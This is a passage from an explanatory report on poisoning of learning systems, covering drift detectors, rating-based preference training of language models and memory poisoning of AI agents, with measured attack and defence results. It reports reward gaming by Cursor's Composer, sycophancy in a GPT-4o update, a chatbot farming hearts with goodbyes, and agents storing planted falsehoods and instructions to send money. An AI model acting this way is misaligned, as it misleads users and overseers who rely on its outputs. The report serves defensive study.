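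To compare the detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk introduced a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness. If M₀ is the performance on clean data and Mₗ the performance at attack level l, then

RLRₗ = (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀

For example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives a loss of 0.25. The table shows each detector's average over the twelve streams, calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | What it monitors | Scattered false labels | Coherent false concepts |
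|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | The distance between one error and the next | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| ECDD | A moving average that favours recent items | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| FHDDM | The share of correct predictions in a recent window | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| RDDM | The same as DDM, but it discards old items | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| WSTD | A statistical comparison of old and new windows | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Robust Boltzmann machine | Reconstruction error, with both protections | 0.82 | 0.75 |

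The scores are hard to interpret. Under the formula, lower is better, but Korycki and Krawczyk treat the highest number as the best. Their formula for combining the five attack levels also can't produce a result above 0.2. The published numbers must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that measures how much performance survives, so they are better evidence of the detectors' order than of the size of the gaps between them. The robust detector came first on all twelve streams under both kinds of attack, and the accuracy graphs are consistent with that result.

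The network also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of items had labels. Another experiment removed its two protections in turn. Limiting the influence of unusual items helped more against scattered labels, and switching off corrupted inputs helped more against coherent concepts. Without either protection, the network was only slightly better than the older detectors.

Korycki and Krawczyk report that, under the coherent attacks, all five rivals ended up doing worse than random guessing. That is a surprisingly strong effect, because 100 false concepts of 250 items make up only 2.5% of the shortest streams and 0.3% of the longest. Even in the shortest, with a million items, an average of about 9,750 honest items would separate one false concept from the next. Gama and colleagues' models recovered from complete reversals within 1,000 items, though on simpler data. Korycki and Krawczyk say that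 the false data hijacked the updating process, but they don't explain why the trees failed to recover in between. They also measured the trees' performance, not how often each detector raised a false alarm or missed a real change, so it is unclear which of these errors the robust detector reduced.

### When false data are common or look normal

The robust detector relies on false data being a small minority. Korycki and Krawczyk think that equal amounts of true and false data are very unlikely, and they tested with at most 25% false labels. Their assumption may be reasonable for a whole stream, but a retraining system acts on a small part of it. In the spam example, the false labels were about 2% of the history but half of the buffer. An attacker who controls many accounts can choose an hour with little traffic and supply most of its labels.

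The detector also relies on false data looking different from real change. In the tests, software generated the false data without adapting them to the detector, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) suggests that such an attacker could succeed. Its experiments used world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. The more closely the researchers made poisoned data resemble clean data, the more trouble filters that look for unusual data had detecting the poison. World models differ from spam filters, but the protections in the Boltzmann machine also depend on false data standing out.

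A detector may be unable to distinguish false data from a real change if the imitation is careful enough. Suppose a thousand users begin marking one company's newsletters as "not spam". The company may have stopped mailing people who never signed up, or it may control the thousand accounts. If the messages and labels are the same in both cases, a detector that has only those data must respond the same way to both. It will either trigger retraining on the false labels or miss the real change. To tell the two cases apart, the system needs other information, such as whether the thousand users are acting independently.

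### What an alarm means

Even without an attacker, an alarm is weak evidence that the right answers have changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports a test of detectors on two real datasets, with thresholds set to give a false alarm in 5% of runs. The researchers chose those thresholds using shuffled data, which removes any pattern over time. When they restored the original order and added no changes, the detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. The inputs within each class had been drifting naturally. Thresholds based on data in the original order eliminated the false alarms, but the detectors could then hardly find the faults the researchers had deliberately added.

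*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found a similar conflict in simulations of 30 days of routine monitoring. One common detector often gave false alarms when it had fewer than about 200 items. Requiring stronger evidence to account for repeated testing reduced false alarms substantially, but often made the detectors worse at finding real drift. Frequent false alarms can also lead engineers to ignore the detector or turn it off, and the system can then miss updates it needs.

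Engineers also cannot infer the amount of poisoning from the number of alarms. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, ran the drift detector EDDM on network traffic from household devices after flipping none, 40% or all of the training labels. With one learning method it raised 0, 15 and 10 alarms respectively, and with another it raised 13, 3 and 10. They warn against treating an alarm as proof of poisoning. The experiment is weak evidence, since it used one dataset without repeated runs. They also report that no alarm coincided with a flipped label, which is odd because they flipped every label in some runs.

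A detector can be just as misleading when it fails to report real drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that this can happen when a detector compares two windows of data. For example, a detector that compares each week with the week before can't detect a change that repeats every week, because both windows contain the same mixture of data. In 500 simulated runs per setting, streams built on this principle almost always behaved as the theory predicted. An attacker would need close control over the timing of the data, and Hinder and colleagues note that the attack may be numerically unstable. Combining detectors with different windows makes drift harder to hide.

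The same blind spot can be useful when engineers choose it on purpose. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand varies by day of the week. Their detector reacted to weekends when its windows were one day long, but with one-week windows it stopped reacting to them and mainly picked out the leak.

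## How can user ratings change a language model for everyone?

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is a report that the answer was good, and a developer can train on it much as a spam filter learns from a "not spam" label. But a rating gives the developer little information, since a thumbs-down might mean that the answer was out of date, that it was rude, or that the user disliked hearing the truth. Tay's users probably never changed its underlying model, but when a developer trains a model directly on ratings, a few people's ratings can affect the answers everyone gets.

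### From a rating to a new model

Preference training makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers people approved of and less likely to give the kinds they didn't. Some companies train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Two popular methods work without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable, which is what a thumbs button provides. *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, found that it performed at least as well as DPO at every model size tested.

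Both methods compare the model in training with a reference model, usually a copy from before the training began. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the comparison as

r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. If training raises an answer's probability from 10% to 20%, r is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers it to 5%, r is about −0.69.

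KTO raises r for approved answers and lowers it for disapproved ones. DPO widens the gap between the preferred answer's r and the rejected answer's r, which it can do without making the preferred answer more common. For example, if the preferred answer falls from 10% to 8% and the rejected one falls from 40% to 4%, the gap still grows.

### Teaching a model about an animal that doesn't exist

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary users could plant false claims in a model through ratings. The attackers could affect the training data only by writing prompts and rating the model's answers, so the model had to generate a false claim before they could approve it.

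The researchers used prompts that led the model to state the falsehood in some replies and the truth in others, and approved only the false replies. If the model had stated the falsehood every time, approval would have taught it little, because training can't raise a probability that is already near 100%. The prompts produced the falsehood in 47% of replies from Qwen 2.5-7B, 68% from Zephyr-7B and 43% from GPT-5. The researchers trained only the first two, both small models with about seven billion weights. The results below are for Zephyr.

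One falsehood concerned an invented African animal called a wag. The training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. After training with KTO, the model had to choose between a statement that treated an invented animal as real and one that didn't. It chose the false statement 51% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. The figure rose to 65% when the attackers' prompts also contained the question later users would ask.

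Random guessing between two options gives 50%, so the weaker attack left the model about as likely to choose the truth as the falsehood. Only the stronger attack made it choose the falsehood more often. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the damage.

### Why the number of false ratings mattered more than their share

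Hillel and colleagues also planted false financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The model chose the false headline 34% of the time even before the attack, because small models often guess when a question is ambiguous. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 (10%), the figure rose to 81%. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones (about 1%), it was still 73%.

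The researchers suggest that false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. For example, approving a good recipe doesn't correct a false claim about the stock market. In a drift detector, by contrast, every honest label helps offset the false ones, because all labels feed into one error rate.

If this explanation is right, millions of honest users do little to protect the model. The explanation should apply best to obscure subjects, because on a popular subject honest users would also rate correct answers, which might cancel some of the false ratings. The experiment didn't test this.

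### Open-ended answers are harder to poison

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which people usually ask chatbots, than on questions with two options. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about invented animals and financial news. False claims appeared when the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, but in only 16% of answers. The comparison with the multiple-choice results isn't quite fair, because the models in the open-ended tests trained at a fifth of the learning rate, though they went through the data three times instead of once.

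Insecure code was the exception. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's open-ended coding answers switched off a check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it knows. Ratings may therefore be more likely to corrupt a model's habits than the facts it states.

Preference training can still teach facts. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The attackers who could only rate answers did worse because approval of an answer to a contrived prompt carried over poorly to ordinary questions.

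The attack was also weak under DPO. The model picked the false option 11% of the time and gave false open-ended answers 5% of the time. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests a reason. The paper poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO training set to make models criticise AI, unasked, whenever the subject came up. Afterwards, two models ranked the poisoned answer higher in about 99% of pairs, but wrote such answers to new prompts only 30% and 7% of the time. DPO had taught them to prefer the poisoned answers without making them likely to write them. The attackers supplied the training data, so they had more power than users who can only rate answers.

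Hillel and colleagues used open models and simulated the ratings, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot. They note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

### Sincere ratings that misled training

Ratings can damage a model even when nobody lies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

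The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it was deciding whether to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. People seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

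OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the older version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI later promised to block releases over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

The users truthfully reported that they liked the answers, but OpenAI relied too heavily on those reports as evidence that the answers were good.

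*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test in which Meta measured a similar trade-off. The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which are hearts users can attach to a reply. They built a reward model from a million examples and varied the weight of its score alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

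| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in actual Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. As a result, the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a high score was little evidence of accuracy.

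Developers can also look for feedback in what users write next, such as "great job" or a rephrased question. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found this signal noisy in two collections of real conversations. In one, many users who praised the model were encouraging it to carry out harmful requests. Training on such praise would make the model less safe.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find user feedback in whole conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback that human readers had marked, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. They also used the content of users' complaints to write better answers, then trained models on those answers. The training helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

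### Companies that train on live feedback

Cursor trains its coding model on live user feedback and can update it every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each new version must pass a set of tests before release. In an A/B test of the method, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor would have missed these improvements if it had ignored the feedback for fear of false reports.

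Cursor also has a model called Tab, which suggests code as people type. Releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next training step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab ended up making 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

One of Cursor's filters created a misleading signal. Cursor's coding model, Composer, works by issuing commands, and Cursor used to discard any attempt that contained an invalid one. Those attempts never counted against the model, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts them as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

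Meta uses live feedback more cautiously for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Before training, Meta filters conversations for safety and privacy, removes near-duplicate prompts, and limits each character to 3% of the conversations.

The team decided not to train the chatbot directly on predicted thumbs-ups. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also found that users often skip it when the model asks a useful question and give it to the final answer instead, which teaches the model not to ask. Meta therefore uses the predictions only to help choose which sample replies go into the training data. The chatbot's main reward comes from comparisons made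 by trained annotators.

A high predicted score can be a bad sign, as it was for the twelfth version. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred that version's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations preferred them only 43.7% of the time. When users tried the new version, one measure of how much they used it fell by 2.9%. Meta now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

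Cursor's account is the best evidence of current practice. Meta's report, published in March 2026, covers versions from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's two accounts are from 2025, by which time it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Meta's report and OpenAI's accounts don't show how either company uses ratings now.

### Limiting the influence of false ratings

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from one person can enter training. Suppose an attack needs 100 false ratings, as in the financial news experiment. If a company counts at most five per user, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The limit would stop one annoyed user but not groups like the spammers who attack Gmail's filter. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such a limit, and Meta's 3% cap applies to characters, not users.

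A limit on how many ratings count from each user matters more when few people rate anything. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so someone who gives one to every reply leaves about as many hearts as a thousand typical users who each chat the same amount. But a limit also discards honest ratings from the heaviest users, who may be the first to notice that an answer is out of date.

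Removing near-duplicate prompts might also weaken the attack, which depends on repeating one claim in many similar conversations. But Meta introduced this step to cut redundancy and doesn't report testing it against attackers.

Another defence gives unreliable raters less influence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability along with the likely correct label, and uses the reliability scores to set how much each example changes the model. The method made training more robust to inconsistent annotators, though the gains may be less precise when the data don't identify who gave each rating. It was designed for datasets in which several people judge the same answers, but a chatbot user usually rates an answer that nobody else has seen, so there is no other rating to compare.

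Several raters can also make the same mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, so many ratings can contain only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. Ratings corroborate each other only if their errors have no common cause, and hiring more annotators for the same workplace doesn't remove that cause.

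Removing inconsistent raters can change the result a lot. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed them in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters had leaned in one direction, so their errors didn't cancel out. A company that keeps such raters trains its model on their bias, but removing them may also exclude people who changed their answers for a good reason.

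Discarding judgements on which people disagree may do little to improve a reward model. Nie and colleagues had three people judge which reply in each pair was more engaging, then tested reward models on pairs where all three agreed. A model trained only on unanimous judgements was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% for one trained on a random person's judgement of every pair. The researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

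*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to train an agent from user feedback without using the rating directly as a reward. After the agent finishes a task and receives one rating with a comment, it tries the task seven more times in copies of the original workspace. A frozen copy of the original model writes a checklist from the task, the first attempt and the feedback. It then scores the new attempts against the checklist without seeing the feedback again, and training favours the attempts that scored best.

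Tan and colleagues made 20%, 50% and 80% of the feedback misleading in separate runs. Performance fell as the share rose, but even at 80% the agent did better than both the untrained model and a version whose checklist came from the task description alone. This may be because the full method's checklist also drew on the first attempt and the files it produced. They also point out that an error that raises or lowers every attempt's score equally has no effect, because training compares the attempts with each other. A program played the user in these tests, and nobody tried to plant a particular falsehood.

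Developers can also avoid ratings altogether where a rule can check the answer, for example by running a program to see whether it passes its tests, but it would be hard to write a rule that checks whether a chat was enjoyable. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that GRPO, a training algorithm often used with rule-based rewards, is essentially immune to poisoned preferences because no outside ratings enter the process. That protection comes from the rule rather than from GRPO itself. Meta trains its characters with a variant of GRPO, but the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, so false preferences could still affect the result.

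## How does a false statement take hold in an AI agent's memory?

A false statement in an agent's memory can do harm without any training, unlike false ratings, which harm a model only if its developer trains on them. Before each task, the software around the model looks up stored notes and adds them to the text the model reads. If one of those notes lists a thief's account number as a supplier's, the invoice assistant may pay the thief.

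### From an email to a payment

The agent reads something, writes a note about it, and may later merge that note with others. When a new request resembles the note, the software retrieves it and the agent acts on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write the process as

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here U is what the agent reads today, M is its memory, and W is the process that writes notes. In a later session, R retrieves the notes relevant to the new request U′, and the model G produces the response y. Someone who controls only part of U, such as one email, can change y without modifying G.

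A false statement enters an agent's memory when the agent writes a note. Dash and colleagues identify four ways such notes get written. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, compress a long conversation to make room, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. The standing policy alone is enough for an assistant that pays invoices to save the new bank details in the supplier's email, because they are obviously relevant to its work.

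Merging can make the statement look more reliable than it was. The email shows only that somebody claims the supplier has moved banks, but a compressed note may record the move as fact. Dash and colleagues point out that the prompts for this step usually don't include an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart. The model also tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance, so an attacker can get a claim into the summary by repeating it across several documents. Agents that write their own procedures can entrench an error further, because they treat each step that runs without a fault as validated, and that would include a payment to a thief's working account.

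Merging notes can also cause true information to lose its trusted status. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) found that combining trusted and untrusted notes left the user's own statements labeled as untrusted, so a model that followed the labels asked the user again for a detail they had already given.

To retrieve notes from memory, an agent usually converts the request and every note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are most similar to the request's. Only a fixed number of notes fit, so a false note can displace a true one. If both are retrieved, the model has to choose between them.

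### Three false exchanges per question

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how much damage plain falsehoods do. The study used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is hidden in about 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model that was given the question and the right answer wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The planted exchanges contained no instructions, and nobody refined them by trial and error. All 360 of them together made up about 1.2% of the stored material.

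Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A planted exchange ranked first for every question, and planted exchanges filled three of the 15 places (20%) in the retrieved material, so the search was returning essentially all the falsehoods written for each question.

The search usually found the true evidence as well. In a closely related run with the same falsehoods, it did so for 119 of the 120 questions, yet accuracy was only 0.317. Most of the errors therefore occurred when the true evidence had been found alongside the falsehoods. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in 13 memory setups. When those systems failed, the evidence they needed had been retrievable ten times as often as it had been missing.

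Telling the model to trust the older of two conflicting notes would not solve this, because the model would then miss real changes. LongMemEval includes questions about facts that have changed, and the system answered 94% of them correctly with a clean memory.

Karunanidhi describes the attack as the weakest of its kind that could be constructed for the study. But it had a large advantage because the model writing the falsehoods was given the exact question. A real attacker would have to guess the question, though it isn't hard to guess that an invoice assistant will look up a supplier's account number.

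### Why the filter refused none of them

The memory system screened everything before storing it. Its filter checked the format, searched for passwords and other secrets, used rules to spot injected instructions, and passed some items to a language model for a final judgement. The filter caught 83% of 250 prompt injections hidden in material an agent reads, but rejected none of the 360 planted exchanges.

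The filter's successes help explain the failure. Its search for secrets caught 155 attacks because they contained text that looked like login details. The rules for injected instructions added no further catches, and the language model caught the rest. A wrong number of playlists contains neither a password nor a command, so the search and the rules have nothing to match.

The filter checks only the sentence, but whether the sentence is false depends on facts outside it. To reject 15 playlists as wrong, it would need a record that the user has 20, and then the agent wouldn't need the memory. In the *ConsistencyGate* (2026) test cases, a language model takes a true statement from a personal conversation and replaces one detail, such as a date or a name, with something plausible but wrong. Both versions have the same sentence structure, and nothing in the wording shows which is true.

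*SMSR* (2026) presents a proof that a filter cannot guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it if the filter follows fixed rules and judges a memory only by its content when the agent retrieves it. The proof assumes that an attacker can always write fluent text that closely matches a given request. It rules out only a guarantee, so such a filter might still stop many real attacks.

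A model can recognize some false statements because they contradict what it learned in training. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* planted false information before quiz questions on machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. Only 82 of 1,064 answers changed, or just under 8%. GPT-5.4 Mini, the strongest model in the test, changed less than 1% of its answers in every subject, while the weakest, Phi3-14B, changed 34% in cybersecurity. A model can't check statements about a customer's playlists or a supplier's bank account in this way, because its training didn't cover them.

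A model may follow its memory over its own correct reasoning. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling. In an arithmetic problem, the agent identified 61 as the correct answer but doubled it anyway and gave 122.

Stricter filters also lose true information. Karunanidhi tested two popular detectors on harmless sentences containing words that often appear in attacks, and each flagged 42.8% of them. An agent using such a detector would not store many ordinary facts about security. Karunanidhi's own filter flagged 3.5% of the same sentences. It also blocked 109 of 124,462 ordinary exchanges because they seemed to contain leaked passwords, though none of those 109 contained an answer needed for the benchmark.

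### Ranking memories by source

If the text doesn't show whether a statement is true, its source might help. Karunanidhi's system gives each memory a trust value based on the channel it came through: 0.7 for the user's own conversation, and 0 for web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents. It then ranks memories by

score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust + other terms

where w_s and w_t set how much similarity and trust count. By default they were 0.60 and 0.15. A memory from the user's conversation therefore gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points over an untrusted one. The untrusted memory could make up for this by being 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question.

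The planted exchanges imitated the question's wording and were 0.32 more similar to it than the true evidence was. This gained them 0.60 × 0.32 = 0.192 points, so they still finished 0.087 points ahead of the true evidence. Accuracy with source ranking, which was on by default when the system shipped, was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without it.

Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45. An untrusted memory now needed a similarity advantage of 0.544, which the planted exchanges didn't have. Karunanidhi tested these weights on three versions of the stored material.

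| Stored material | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with the larger trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the planted falsehoods are untrusted | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| The planted falsehoods and much harmless material are untrusted | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| No falsehoods, but the needed evidence is untrusted | 0.858 | 0.042 |

The 0.700 result overstates the benefit of ranking untrusted material lower. None of the harmless untrusted material held an answer, so pushing it down the ranking also removed distractions. When the evidence itself was untrusted, the search found it for none of the 120 questions. The model then mostly declined to answer, which is safer than inventing something but still leaves the user without a fact the system had stored.

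That version is an extreme case, because all the needed evidence was untrusted. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the share of evidence that is untrusted, so a system with 10% untrusted evidence would lose about 10% of its answers. An invoice assistant could lose a much larger share of its answers about bank details, because suppliers announce changes by email, the same channel a thief would use. If the assistant weighted trust heavily, it would disregard true notices and keep paying closed accounts.

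The larger weight may even have suppressed honest evidence more strongly than lies. When only the planted falsehoods were untrusted, they still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places, while honest untrusted evidence filled none. This is probably because only the falsehoods copied the question's wording.

Karunanidhi concludes that no single weight would work in this system, and proposes instead that the search reserve some places for untrusted memories and cap how many can appear. Karunanidhi did not build or test this. Reserving places would keep untrusted memories from disappearing altogether, but it would not separate the true ones from the false. If three of the 15 places were reserved, the three planted exchanges could fill them all, just as they did with no defence. If only one were reserved, a supplier's real notice would have to outrank the imitation to appear. The proposal also relies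 on accurate source labels, which attackers may be able to corrupt.

The arithmetic applies to any system that adds trust and similarity in this way, but the accuracy figures come from one memory system, one search method and one answering model. Karunanidhi's company makes the memory system, and the finding that its default setting had no effect does not favor the company.

### How readily agents store and use falsehoods

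Karunanidhi wrote the falsehoods directly into memory, subject only to the filter. In practice an agent also has to decide that a statement is worth keeping. Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to test this with 3,240 constructed cases. They gave two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, the same language model and tried six kinds of attack:

- explicit commands to remember something
- commands that take effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion
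- claims repeated until the agent includes them in a summary
- fabricated facts
- invented records of past successes
- tasks that lead the agent to write a harmful procedure

The fabricated facts most closely resemble a false report. For example, one network document says that people normally re-enter their passwords on a certain outside website to stay connected to the Wi-Fi. OpenClaw stored 8.33% of such facts and HERMES stored 64.50%. In later sessions, OpenClaw's behaviour reflected 5.93% of the facts it had stored, compared with 42.12% for HERMES. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all fabricated facts that were stored and later reflected in behaviour, which is about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for HERMES.

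Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. OpenClaw may also miss more real changes, but the benchmark didn't measure how many useful true facts each agent kept.

Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks with obvious signals, such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Retraining or adapting the defences did little to improve overall detection. The tests were partly artificial because, in settings such as email and web browsing, the researchers placed the malicious text beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it.

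Torres and colleagues tested a message claiming that a colleague's email address had changed, much like the supplier's email. It was one example of an attack they tried in 16 scenarios, using five memory designs and four models. Each agent had already processed a simulated week of office emails and meetings. On average, the agents stored the malicious content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

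These rates are far above OpenClaw's, probably because most of the memory designs stored whatever they received. The attackers could also reword their messages to resemble the user's likely requests. ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks as examples to learn from, was the least likely to act on the planted memories, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. When asked to look for prompt injection, ChatGPT caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that described false facts or made polite requests.

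### Memories that lie dormant

A false memory may have no effect for weeks, until someone makes a relevant request. Pulipaka and colleagues studied this delay by hiding optimised instructions in documents to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The attack began as prompt injection, but the stored note looked like any other preference.

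GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the invented notes about preferences, beliefs and conversation style, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2%. Of the notes meant to change how the assistant used its tools, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% and Claude stored 6.5%. A cruder attack, which put an invented fact inside a fake user review, worked less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude.

The researchers then tested what happened in new conversations after a note was in memory. With every model, the system retrieved the note for at least 90% of related requests, compared with 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Once a related note was in the assistant's context, it influenced 42% to 89% of sessions, depending on the model and the type of task.

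Across all steps combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related tasks involving tools, but in no more than 5% of unrelated ones. A user who checked the assistant with a few random questions would therefore probably notice nothing. A false account number would likewise stay hidden until the supplier's next invoice.

Most of this took place in simulated sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product stored the false memory in 24 cases. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the simulations, so these figures don't show how often a new attack would work.

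Warnings in the assistant's standing instructions helped, but not reliably. With one carefully optimised warning, the model Kimi-K2.6 stored 6.2% of preference-type notes, down from 95%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the warning, the share rose to 64.6%.

### What happens over many sessions

A real agent keeps working after it stores a false note, and its later notes may bury the falsehood or repeat it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed this process through 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. The tasks ran in a sandbox, and the planted text was again an instruction, such as to send $10 to a certain account. The results therefore measure how long an injected instruction lasts, which may differ from how long a plain false statement lasts.

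The researchers added the instruction to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows the results for five memory systems when the instruction had not been optimised and all the tasks in a sequence were of the same type.

| Memory system | Sequences in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
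|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Mem0 extracts short facts from each session, and the instruction was often lost in that step. Graphiti nearly always stored the instruction, but its search returns facts about how people and things are related, not the original text. In one banking sequence, Graphiti's memory contained the instruction word for word, but the facts it retrieved did not include it.

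The agents also made new copies of the instruction by recording what they had done when they followed it. Each record became another note supporting the same behaviour. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these later copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching notes can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The notes don't corroborate one another, though, because they all come from the same planted text.

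The attack was weaker when memory already held about 48 harmless conversations. Letta then retrieved the instruction in 7.9% of later tasks, down from 55.7%, and the agent never acted on it. With the other four systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. Even these low rates can add up over a long sequence of tasks. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45% of sequences.

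Karunanidhi's falsehoods did much more damage, even though they competed with about 250 other exchanges for each question. This is probably because each one closely matched a question the user was about to ask, whereas a single instruction to send money has little in common with most requests. As with the false ratings about financial news, honest material on other subjects gave little protection.

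## How strong must the evidence be before a system changes?

The invoice assistant can't tell from an email alone whether a supplier has moved banks. But if it has data on how often suppliers move and how often false notices arrive, it can use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that the claim is true. How high that probability must be before the assistant acts on the email depends on how much harm would come from accepting a false notice and how much from rejecting a true one.

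### One report, two reports and a copy

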